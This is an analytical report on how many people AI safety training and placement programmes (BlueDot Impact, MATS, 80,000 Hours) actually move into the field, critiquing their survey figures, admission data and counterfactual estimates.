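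The first row assumes that none of the 105 would be working on AI safety without the course, which BlueDot doesn't claim. The second row assumes that the course redirected all 20 and made no difference to the other 85, which understates its effect if it brought some of those 85 into the field sooner. The third row is there because BlueDot writes at one point in its analysis that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but counts all 20 in its conclusion.

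The last column shows what the same results would have cost at BlueDot's 2023 cost per student, which it expected to fall to £550 in 2024. The 2022 course was cheap partly because it was basic. The curriculum was a fixed list of readings, and the organisers looked for discussion leaders by messaging people they knew at the last minute. BlueDot doesn't explain what the £440 covers, and running the logistics alone took one person three months.

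These figures exclude what other organisations later spent on the same people. If some of the 20 went on to a MATS fellowship, for which donors paid $40,800 per extra place, the full cost of getting them into the field was several times higher than £7,520. Still, even £37,000 would be a modest price for someone who spends years doing useful safety research and would otherwise have done something else. The course looks like a poor investment only if nearly all of the 20 would have entered the field anyway, or if their work turns out to have little value.

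### Would they have entered anyway?

In a before-and-after comparison, every change during the period counts as an effect of the course. The AI safety field grew quickly during those two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which both now employ BlueDot alumni, opened in 2023. BlueDot says there are now far more opportunities for graduates and gives this as a reason to expect more from its current courses. But more opportunities also make it easier to enter the field without a course.

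People's circumstances had also changed. The 105 would include any student who finished a degree in 2023 and took the safety job they had always wanted.

BlueDot's division of the new entrants allows for some of this. If all 85 would have entered eventually, about 26% of the 324 people who weren't yet in the field would have done so without the course. That seems plausible for people keen enough to apply, but it can't be checked from the study. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 324 originally wanted an AI safety career. If 100 did, 85% of them succeeded, and if 250 did, only 34% succeeded.

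BlueDot also didn't publish a follow-up of the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer. A follow-up could have given a rough idea of how many people enter AI safety without the course. When Jones looked up a few of the people BlueDot had turned down for the March 2024 course, some were seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded.

The 105 is therefore a reasonable count of people who entered the field, but a poor estimate of how many did so because of the course. The 20 is a much better guess, though it depends on BlueDot's judgement of its own course, and BlueDot hasn't published the individual cases.

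### Choosing applicants

BlueDot could get more from each place if it knew which applicants would benefit most. For the March 2024 course, Jones checked whether application ratings, which ran from "strong no" to "strong yes", predicted how people did:

| Outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator recommended them | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
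| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), meaning that a gap at least that large would appear by luck about 4% of the time if the ratings predicted nothing. But Jones tested three outcomes, and three unrelated tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold by luck. So the evidence that the ratings predict anything is fairly weak. Facilitators may also be impressed by the same things as reviewers, such as clear writing, whether or not those things lead to a career.

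People rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants", which Jones saw as another sign that the ratings worked. But a "strong yes" rating was itself one of the three ways to qualify as a strong participant, so the neutral group's share would have been lower even if the ratings were random.

The comparison covers only people BlueDot accepted, so the ratings might still separate good applicants from the hopeless ones it rejected. But Jones's check on rejected applicants suggests that BlueDot turned away some good people too.

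Interviews with participants suggested why the top-rated people did no better on projects or attendance. They were often keener, but many had senior jobs and little time, and some skipped the project because they already did similar work. These people count as failures if success is measured by projects, but they would count as successes if it were measured by the number of alumni working in AI safety two years later, even though the course may have changed nothing for them.

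Jones planned to start favouring PhD students, 27% of whom submitted high-quality projects, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. He also planned to keep giving undergraduates lower priority because they missed more sessions. These priorities make sense for running good discussion groups but could be a mistake for redirecting careers, since undergraduates are usually less committed to a career path. Nobody tracked these participants' later careers to check.

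The applicants most likely to get AI safety jobs aren't always the best ones to admit. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of getting a safety job with the course and 70% without it, and another has a 30% chance with it and 5% without it. Admitting the first does more for BlueDot's conversion rate, but admitting the second adds more to the field, because the course raises the second applicant's chance by 25 percentage points and the first's by only 10.

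### Figures for 2025 and 2026

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published annual totals for applications or offers in 2025 or 2026. *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a job advertisement by the recruitment service Jack & Jill, gives the closest figures, which are hundreds of applications a week and about 3,000 participants a year. These numbers are rough and meant to attract job candidates, so they can't be used to calculate an admission rate.

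The alumni figures are also hard to reconcile. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said it had trained about 5,000 people, around 1,000 of whom worked in "high-impact jobs", and planned to place another 1,000 that year. The *Technical AI Safety* page now gives more than 10,000 people trained, with "100s now working on making AI go well". The number in relevant work has apparently fallen even though the number trained has doubled. The two pages probably use different definitions, but neither gives them.

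BlueDot Impact says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The page doesn't specify which graduates this covers, what counts as impactful or whether the roles have to be new. If the figure applied to all 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people, but in an earlier post about recruiting founders, BlueDot Impact estimated that only about 2,000 people in the world worked full-time on AI safety. Unless the field has grown enormously since then, the 25% must cover a smaller group of graduates or a wider range of work (BlueDot also teaches biosecurity).

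In 2022, 24% of BlueDot Impact's applicants didn't get an offer. It now rejects more than half of applications to AGI Strategy, the course most people take first. It looks for people who are already applying for jobs, going to events or building things, and asks applicants to consider whether they will act on the course within six months. Selecting people who are already applying for jobs would raise the 25% figure even if the course had no effect.

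## MATS: where applicants come from and what fellows do afterwards

MATS mostly recruits people who already know something about AI safety. In 2023 it expected fellows to know about as much as someone who had finished the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a forerunner of BlueDot's current courses. MATS's records are therefore more useful for studying the later steps between seeing AI risk media and working in AI safety than the early ones.

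The most detailed admissions figures come from 31 linked analyses dated 10 May 2026. They are unsigned and on a separate website from MATS's own. The publisher still seems to be MATS (2026), because whoever wrote them had anonymised application records from five cohorts, mentors' ratings of fellows and alumni survey results, and recommended changes to the next admissions round. A contractor may have done the work. One technical note ends "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding agent wrote at least part of it.

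The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but the table beside it shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The admissions counts are more reliable. The 2,210 completed applications in one analysis, minus seven duplicates, match the 2,203 in another, and the offers and waiting-list places add up to the number of people mentors ranked.

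### The summer 2026 admissions round

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the first five counts below and the number of offers. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* gives the number who accepted. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with its own research projects.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
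| Passed an AI screen | 1,991 | 90% | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 40% | 36% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 65% | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% | 9% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% | 6% |
| Accepted the offer | 108 | 86% | 5% |

The AI screen removed only people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. A language model then scored the rest, and this step cut the most people. For empirical research, the largest track, research skills counted for 50% of the total, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams. An applicant with equal marks in all three categories would lose a fifth of their total if their research had been in a distant field (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.80).

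MATS says that roughly the top 600 applicants advance to the streams, about 200 fewer than the table shows. Three special routes that let people advance without a high enough score may explain part of the gap. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines these routes.

About 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. These groups overlap because applicants could choose several tracks, and an offer counts in every track the person chose.

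Getting into MATS has become much harder. It accepted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) for summer 2023 and the same share the following winter. By summer 2026, offers had nearly doubled but applicants had almost quintupled. In September 2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) put the growth in applications at 70% a year. This roughly fits the rise from 461 in summer 2023 to 1,454 in summer 2025, but growth averaged only about 37% a year between the summers of 2024 and 2026.

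More applicants have not clearly led to better fellows. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026. This is a weak test, because the number of applicants changed little between the first and last of those cohorts, and mentors may judge fellows against each other. When the analyses came out, mentors had not yet rated fellows from the much larger summer 2026 round.

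Admission is also an imperfect sign of ability. In three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Part of the reason must be that the comparison covers only people who got in, as with BlueDot's application ratings. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those admitted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants.

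### Where applicants heard about MATS

MATS has published little about where its applicants come from. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, included a chart of 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" and concluded that fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. But the answers came from a form for people interested in the summer 2023 programme, some of whom may never have applied. MATS was also advertising mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety job boards and Slack groups, and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so it would mostly have heard from people already in those communities.

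For that summer MATS also tried a Twitter post and a mention on Robert Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the quality of applicants to fall somewhat, but reported in May 2023 that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. This was an early impression, because applications were still open, and it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. For example, if Miles's viewers had sent 20 of the 461 applications and MATS had accepted them at the usual 15%, he would have brought in three fellows.

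More recently, MATS sponsored the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, as its host explains in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd. The interview was not part of the sponsorship, but the host and the show notes gave listeners dedicated web addresses for the summer programme. MATS should therefore know how many people used them, though it doesn't appear to have published the number.

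The overall rise in applications can't fill that gap. The summer 2026 round received 71% more applications than the previous round, but MATS had also shortened the application, so that most people finished it in one or two hours (MATS, 2026). A shorter form would attract more applications even if nobody had heard the podcast.

A source's share of applicants can be very different from its share of fellows. Here is an invented round of about the same size:

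| Source | Applicants | Admission rate | Fellows | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 300 (15%) | 2% | 6 | 5% |
| Someone in the field | 200 (10%) | 20% | 40 | 33% |
| Everything else | 1,500 (75%) | 5% | 74 | 62% |

Surveys would show that video brought in more of these applicants than personal contacts did, but far fewer of the fellows. MATS doesn't appear to have published both sets of figures for any real cohort, but its selection process would tend to produce this pattern. The multiplier favours people who have already done related research. The type of reference that best predicted selection was one from someone at an AI safety organisation, which a person who has only watched videos is unlikely to have. BlueDot's acceptance rates also varied widely by source, even for an introductory course.

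MATS gives both figures for only one group, people who had applied before. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, they made up 26% of applicants but 46% of those whom mentors ranked. Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of the difference to earlier stages of selection and thinks that streams don't treat the two groups very differently. But among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the streams still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a substantial difference.

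This makes sources harder to compare. Someone might apply in 2025 because of a video, get rejected, spend a year doing research and get in on the second attempt. When asked how they heard about the programme, they might reasonably answer "I applied last year". An analyst who looked only at first attempts would conclude that the video had failed. MATS asks people whether they have applied before but not when, so it can't easily use that answer alone to follow a group of newcomers from one round to the next.

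### What alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, most of whom had finished between about six months and two years earlier. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they have harmful goals) and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which together give the headline figure of 78%.

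That is about 56 people. The share for all alumni would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't reply worked on AI safety, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If those 85 were half as likely as the respondents to be in the field, the share would be about 57%.

Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post.

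A smaller follow-up was less encouraging. Some fellows stay for an extension of about four months. About five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, MATS contacted the 36 fellows who had done it, and 18 replied. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Only one was at a technical safety organisation, while six were doing independent research and four were on PhD programmes. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI) and had done so.

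MATS had selected these fellows a second time, accepting 72% of those who applied for the extension. Their lower rate is probably partly due to the short delay, and with 18 people, each one changes the result by almost six percentage points. The report is still useful because MATS asked directly about unemployment and called the three cases a partial failure of its own support for people leaving the programme.

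The third-quarter 2025 survey is larger, with 123 respondents, but easier to misread. MATS warns that participation was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. If the survey went to all of its roughly 450 alumni, about 27% replied. The analysis by cohort covers 106 of the respondents. It counts a blank answer about funding as no funding, which lowers some figures, while self-selection raises them.

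The respondents most often credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The commentary ranks skills below contacts and credentials, but that order holds only if the last three counts are added together, and one person may be included in all three.

In late 2025 MATS told prospective applicants that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, but it did not say how it got this figure. After the 2024 survey it had said that it was looking up where every former fellow worked. The 80% may come from that search, in which case it would not depend on who answers surveys. A later advertisement for the summer 2026 programme applied "about 80%" to alumni in general, without a cut-off date. The newer figure of 75% covers everyone who finished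 before 2026. If two-thirds of those people had graduated before 2025 and 80% of them were still in the field, the rate for 2025 graduates would be 65%. The rate could be lower because many of them were still studying or looking for jobs.

### Public career records

An independent researcher examined the public profiles of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships, including 218 from MATS, to avoid relying on who replies to surveys. The share still working in AI safety was very close to MATS's own figure, which is some evidence that the people who ignore MATS's surveys haven't mostly left the field.

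This is limited reassurance, though. The researcher used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of AI safety work and regarded the results as a rough guide. The dataset includes people who were still on a fellowship, and counting them as working in the field would raise the share. MATS had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and the dataset contains only about half that number. Someone who left AI safety might also have an out-of-date profile that still lists a fellowship as their latest position, which a survey would have given them a chance to correct.

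Public records show the order of events much better. Of the 218 MATS fellows, 15.1% had done another fellowship beforehand and 6.9% did one afterwards. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 9.5% had done another fellowship beforehand and 20.2% did one afterwards. Most MATS fellows therefore seem to arrive without an earlier fellowship, although they may have taken a course or belonged to a student group.

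Across all nine programmes, 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the programmes' alumni successes could double-count them.

### Who counts as working on AI safety

In the 2024 survey, alumni classified themselves. Someone whose job was half safety and half product development could choose either category or both. Fellows on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment or control, but some also chose capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. One respondent was a postdoc in an unrelated subject who thought about alignment in their spare time, and analysts could disagree about whether to count that person.

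The biggest uncertainty in that survey is how to count independent research. Without it, the share working on AI safety falls from 78% to 49%. Some independent researchers have grants and produce important work. Others may be doing unpaid projects while they look for a job. In the spring 2024 follow-up, several people were continuing independent research while they searched for permanent positions. Reporting paid and unpaid research separately would be more informative.

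How jobs at AI companies are counted matters just as much. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni. 40 work on AI safety at non-profits, universities or government bodies, 20 are on safety teams at AI companies, 5 have other jobs at those companies, 15 do independent safety research, 10 work elsewhere, and the remaining 10 can't be accounted for.

| Rule | Unknowns left out | Unknowns counted as not in the field |
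|---|---|---|
| Count everyone at AI companies | 80 of 90 (89%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Count only their safety teams | 75 of 90 (83%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Count nobody at AI companies | 55 of 90 (61%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The same set of invented alumni can give rates from 55% to 89%. Leaving out alumni whose outcomes are unknown assumes that they resemble the rest. This seems too generous, since people with safety jobs are often easy to find on an employer's website. Counting them all as failures is too strict. A programme can avoid the choice by publishing the number of alumni whose outcomes are unknown.

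People disagree about whether to count safety teams at AI companies, partly because they disagree about whether their work reduces AI risk. Members of these teams can study the most advanced models and influence how companies use them, but critics worry that their work also makes the products easier to sell and so speeds up development. The independent researcher estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams, so including them or not would change the overall share only slightly. Including or excluding the safety teams could change it much more. MATS's late-2025 announcement gives only a combined total of more than 200 alumni at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and at non-profits and public bodies, so readers can't apply their own rule about which jobs to count.

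Small decisions about whom to count can also greatly change the reported rate of a rare outcome. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents in 2024 worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%. Of the five people originally counted, two had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and two had replied after MATS collected the data for its charts. Including the two late replies would give 4.1%, but MATS considered that misleading because it had left out other late replies too. MATS had argued in 2023 that one additional typical fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. On that view even 7% hardly affects the programme's value, but the difference between the figures matters more if capabilities work is more harmful than MATS assumed.

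Two employment percentages from the 2025 survey are not safe to quote. Its cohort table lists about 95% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. It lists all 18 people from the latest extension as working at frontier labs. The commentary on the same table gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+". The most likely explanation for these inconsistencies is an error in how the analysis sorted employers.

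### What fellows would otherwise have done

MATS has asked two cohorts what they would have been doing without the programme. In summer 2023, 50% said they might have done research independently, 46% might have studied or practised independently and 41% might have worked at a technology company (people could choose several answers). In an optional survey, 17 people also judged how usefully they would have spent the summer without MATS. Nine said "somewhat less usefully" and eight said "much less usefully".

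The next winter MATS asked fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" and told them to choose the category that fitted best. The most common answers were:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a technology company, not on alignment (21%)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%)
- taking classes (13%)

If each person chose one answer, 37% expected to spend the winter on alignment research anyway. However, MATS's summary describes the question as allowing several answers, despite the instruction. In that case, the two research groups could overlap and the share could be as low as 24%. The drop in independent research since the summer doesn't show that MATS had started admitting different people, because the earlier cohort could choose more options.

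Fellows answered at the start of the winter programme, so hindsight couldn't have shaped their answers. But the question covers only that winter, and a fellow who would have spent it at a technology company might have joined an AI safety organisation the following year. Another who would have done independent research might have run out of money and given up. One fellow expected to join the Astra Fellowship, another programme in Berkeley. If MATS had never existed, similar programmes might have been larger, which no applicant could be expected to allow for.

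The 2024 survey asked alumni about publications instead. Seventy-eight per cent said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must be a share of that smaller group, or perhaps 38 people. Combining the two answers also makes it hard to estimate how many publications depended on MATS. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means 70%, and each person had one publication, MATS made between about 11 and 27 of them possible, depending on how many people gave each answer. Another 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

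Thirty per cent of alumni in that survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. This is weak evidence that MATS selects applicants who were already committed, since people willing to do full-time research unpaid would probably have kept trying to enter the field. But when MATS asked some earlier alumni why they would have accepted so little, they mentioned savings, jobs to return to and the free housing and food. All of them also already knew how the programme had turned out.

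Kidd accepts that many fellows were already heading into AI safety before MATS. Kidd has explained that MATS puts more emphasis on speeding up researchers than on converting newcomers, partly because training a researcher takes so long. Even among rejected applicants, Kidd says, many are proficient researchers or engineers. Most fellows therefore probably decided to work on AI safety before they applied, and a survey that starts with MATS will miss whatever led to that decision.

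## Job placements and whether the job would have been filled anyway

80,000 Hours counts placements from both its job board and its headhunting service, which gives hiring managers lists of candidates. A placement is a known case of someone taking a job they found through one of these services. 80,000 Hours applies a much stricter test to some of the headhunting cases.

### The job board

In 2024 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 5,498 vacancies, which people clicked on 961,519 times. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found opportunities there, or about one for every 6,800 clicks. That count includes only the placements 80,000 Hours hears about, usually long after the click.

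"Opportunities" here covers volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, and the organisation's later totals also include contract work, scholarships and fellowships such as MATS. Someone who finds MATS on the board and gets in therefore counts as a placement, although they will probably be looking for a job a few months later.

80,000 Hours learned of about 181 new placements from its later survey of 91 organisations. "New" seems to mean new to 80,000 Hours, so some of these people may have started in 2024 or earlier. Placements therefore didn't necessarily rise from 142 to 181 in a year.

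At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. 80,000 Hours doesn't define a top candidate or say whether large employers count for more than small ones. This share suggests that the board reaches people employers want. But nearly four-fifths of top candidates came from elsewhere, so many employers would probably have had good people to choose from without it. The board was also sending more weak candidates than in 2024, though employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10.

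80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times the number it has tracked, because of delays and gaps in reporting. That seems plausible, since a person who applies in November may not start until spring, and by then neither they nor their employer has much reason to tell a job board.

But a count that misses many placements can still lead people to overstate how many the board caused. Suppose the true number for 2024 was 426, three times the published 142, and nine in ten of those people would otherwise have seen the same vacancy on the employer's website or heard about it from a friend. Then only about 43 placements depended on the board, less than a third of the published count.

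### Headhunting

Headhunters know which names they sent and can ask the hiring manager about each one, so they can better estimate whether a placement would have happened without them. 80,000 Hours first ran a headhunting service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. Since the service restarted in 2023, it has run 491 searches, and 80,000 Hours says these had some counterfactual effect on 24 placements, or about one for every 20 searches.

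80,000 Hours also reports 15 cases from 2025 that meet a stricter test: the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person, and the person hadn't applied by another route. Most likely, these 15 are among the 24, though 80,000 Hours doesn't confirm this. The other nine would then be all the cases from 2023 and 2024, plus any from 2025 that didn't meet the stricter test.

The number of searches is easier to reconcile. Of the 491 searches, 98 were in 2023 and 129 in 2024, which leaves 264 for the part of 2025 that the review covers. That is a big jump, but in April 2025 the team launched an automated system that cut the staff time per search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. Over half of the searches were recent, and some may have led to placements after the review came out, so one in 20 is probably too low as a final success rate.

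Most suggested candidates don't get the job. In 2023 and 2024 the team sent employers 5,376 names. Even if all 24 placements came from those names, that is only one placement per 224 names. In late 2025 the service generated 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager hadn't known about and went on to contact, but a lead is still several steps away from a job. A 2026 advertisement for a headhunter, reposted by the careers site Escape the City, lists helping to place "multiple people" as a goal for the first year.

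From 2025 to August 2026, the service helped place more than 40 people, according to Lucia De Santis, who coordinated a post about vacancies at 80,000 Hours. "Helped place" could include people the employer already had in mind, so subtracting the earlier 15 would not show how many more people had passed the strict test.

Even the strict test doesn't fully support 80,000 Hours' claim that the roles in the 15 cases probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise. An employer probably wouldn't have hired someone it had never considered and who hadn't applied, but it could have hired somebody else. De Santis reports that roughly half of the people eventually hired for roles the team searches for were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates, so employers often fill these posts with people the headhunters could not have suggested. It is not known how many posts stay empty.

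### The person and the post

Surveys of alumni and audiences cover whether respondents would have taken such a job anyway. Whether the job would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good is a separate question for employers.

Priya, an invented software engineer at a bank, sees a junior research post on the job board, applies and gets it. Without the board she would have stayed in banking for the rest of her career, so the placement is fully counterfactual for her. Suppose her research is worth 100 units a year, and the runner-up, Tom, would have done work worth 80. Because the employer would otherwise have hired Tom, the work done in that post is worth only 20 units a year more.

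The total gain also depends on what Tom does next:

| Without Priya | With Priya | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tom takes the post (80) | Priya takes it (100) and Tom leaves the field | 20 |
| Tom takes the post (80) and a second post stays empty | Priya takes the first post (100) and Tom takes the second (60) | 80 |
| The post stays empty (0) | Priya takes it (100) | 100 |

Priya's own story is the same in all three rows, so she would give the same answer each time if surveyed about what she would have done otherwise.

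A placement can also add value when the person would have worked in AI safety anyway. Suppose Amira already has a job in AI safety, where her work is worth 70. A headhunter places her in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, where her work is worth 100, and a newcomer takes her old job and does work worth 65. The total rises from 70 to 165, a gain of 95.

Tom's second post may have had a runner-up as well, so one hire can set off a chain of moves. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. If good candidates outnumber posts, it will usually end with a person leaving, and the newcomer adds only the differences in quality between each person hired and the runner-up for that post. If posts outnumber good candidates, the newcomer adds nearly one full worker to the field.

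### Why the gap might be large

80,000 Hours once put much more emphasis on replaceability, the extent to which another suitable person would have filled the same post. It sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, because someone else would have done the work. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), one of its founders apologised for this and worried that it had discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations. A hire can still make a difference because the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who misses out is free to do something else useful.

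How much better the best candidate is than the second best depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated this in a spreadsheet. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the top two shrinks as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the gap can grow as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional.

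For example, suppose the best two applicants are 2.5 and 2.2 standard deviations above average on the underlying normal scale. Under the log-normal version, their output is e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 and e^2.2 ≈ 9.0 times that of the median applicant. An employer that hires the second instead of the first loses more than three median applicants' worth of output, but still gets about three-quarters of what the first would have produced.

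The model also assumes that employers can tell who is best. Adding random errors to the employer's assessments shrank the gaps. Applicants may also vary less than the general population, since people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply and overqualified people look for something more senior. The model's author was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs, but suspected that output varies widely at the top in difficult, creative work such as research.

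When an employer hires several people at once, the loss from missing one of them depends on how highly that person ranked. In the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, so an employer with ten places is barely worse off without its tenth choice. If it loses its first choice, the eleventh candidate gets the free place, and the loss is the much larger difference between the first and eleventh. In a large fellowship cohort, too, the last few people admitted are probably almost interchangeable with the first few rejected, but the best fellow is harder to replace.

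In a survey of 25 people at a 2024 meeting for leaders in effective altruism, Rethink Priorities asked employers to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the role empty. On average, they wanted $88,737 to accept the second choice for a junior role and $272,222 to leave it empty. For a senior role, the averages were $455,278 and $1,450,000. By these averages, the second choice would provide about two-thirds of the value of the first in both cases.

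These answers give a rough value for a placement if we know p, the chance that the employer would otherwise have hired its second choice:

Gain = p × (gap between first and second) + (1 − p) × (gap between first and nobody)

| Chance that the second choice would have filled the post | Junior role | Senior role |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 90% | $107,000 | $555,000 |
| 50% | $180,000 | $953,000 |
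| 0% | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |

The table does not account for what the second-choice candidate does instead. It also relies on some uncertain answers. Responses to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, some respondents found the questions too difficult, and most of the organisations did not specialise in AI safety. A few very high answers raise the averages, so the medians are also useful. The median gap between the first and second choice was $50,000 for a junior role and $225,000 for a senior one.

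The survey gives one reason to think that jobs sometimes stay empty even when somebody could fill them. The median value of a second-choice candidate for a junior job was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be close to the cost of hiring them. An employer might then reasonably hire nobody and advertise again later.

The same respondents valued a new person joining the effective altruism community, with the lifetime potential of a typical junior hire, at just over $2 million on average. That is 23 times the value of hiring the first choice instead of the second for one junior role. The $2 million figure covers a whole career and assumes that the person would not otherwise have joined the community. An organisation that multiplied its number of placements by $2 million would be making that assumption about everyone it placed, including people who were already on their way into the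 field.

An employer may also create a post for someone it particularly wants, and then there is no runner-up. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens in AI safety, but interviews by MATS Research suggest when it is most likely. In late 2025 it spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire them. Someone who needs little supervision could therefore join without taking anyone else's place, and someone who can supervise three juniors might create three more posts. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had internal limits on staff numbers, so each new hire there probably does take a place someone else could have filled.

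### Which roles are short of candidates

The likely size of the gap therefore depends on the role. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 people who run organisations working on AGI. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff (people who help a leader run an organisation), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering AI safety, roughly estimated that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. By contrast, they said vacancies for programme managers, operations staff and similar roles often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. Counting applications would therefore make these jobs look easier to fill than they are.

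Seniority also matters within research, where MATS Research found a shortage mainly of people who could set their own direction and supervise others. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers hiring for engineering, research, communications and policy roles most wanted people who could lead work independently.

All of this evidence is informal, and some comes from organisations with something to promote. Kairos and Constellation were announcing a residency for generalists, and BlueDot ended by recommending its own course. The MATS finding is more persuasive because it is awkward for MATS, which trains many junior researchers and was asking for donations in the same post.

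In mid-2025 80,000 Hours said that the number of impactful roles was the main limit on its headhunting. A year later De Santis described the breadth and quality of its candidate data as the biggest constraint. This could mean that suitable people had become scarcer relative to vacancies, but automation had also made searches so quick that the database would have mattered more anyway.

Junior researchers, at least, are not scarce. Weronika Żurek estimates that there will be 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, while Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 fellows from programs for other kinds of work. Kairos and Constellation also estimate that a few thousand researchers already work in AI safety, so one year's research fellows could nearly equal the existing research workforce. Fewer than 2,000 may be looking for jobs, because some people do two fellowships and others go back to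 university. But unless employers expand very quickly, many fellows will be competing for the same jobs.

One more typical junior researcher therefore probably adds something much closer to Priya's 20 units than to her 100, at least in their first job. Kairos and Constellation also think that extra researchers now add less, especially outside the top 10%. An exceptional researcher could still add a lot, particularly if output is as uneven as in the log-normal model.

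Today's juniors could later become the supervisors whom employers can't find, and a funder who looked only at this year's vacancies would miss that. But gaining that experience takes time, and employers told MATS Research that they expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They also found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools, because they could recognise badly designed code. If employers stop hiring juniors, fewer people will get the experience to become senior.

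People with skills from other fields may be able to help sooner. Several of the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. The audience's existing skills therefore matter a lot when measuring the effect of AI risk media. A documentary that persuades an experienced civil servant to move into AI policy could add more than a documentary that leads ten computer science students into research fellowships, even though the second produces ten times as many placements.

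## Counterfactual credit: redirection, acceleration and shared claims

Once an organisation knows how many people moved into AI safety, it can estimate its counterfactual impact with a short formula:

Impact = people who moved × chance each would not have moved otherwise × years gained × value per year − value of what they would have done instead

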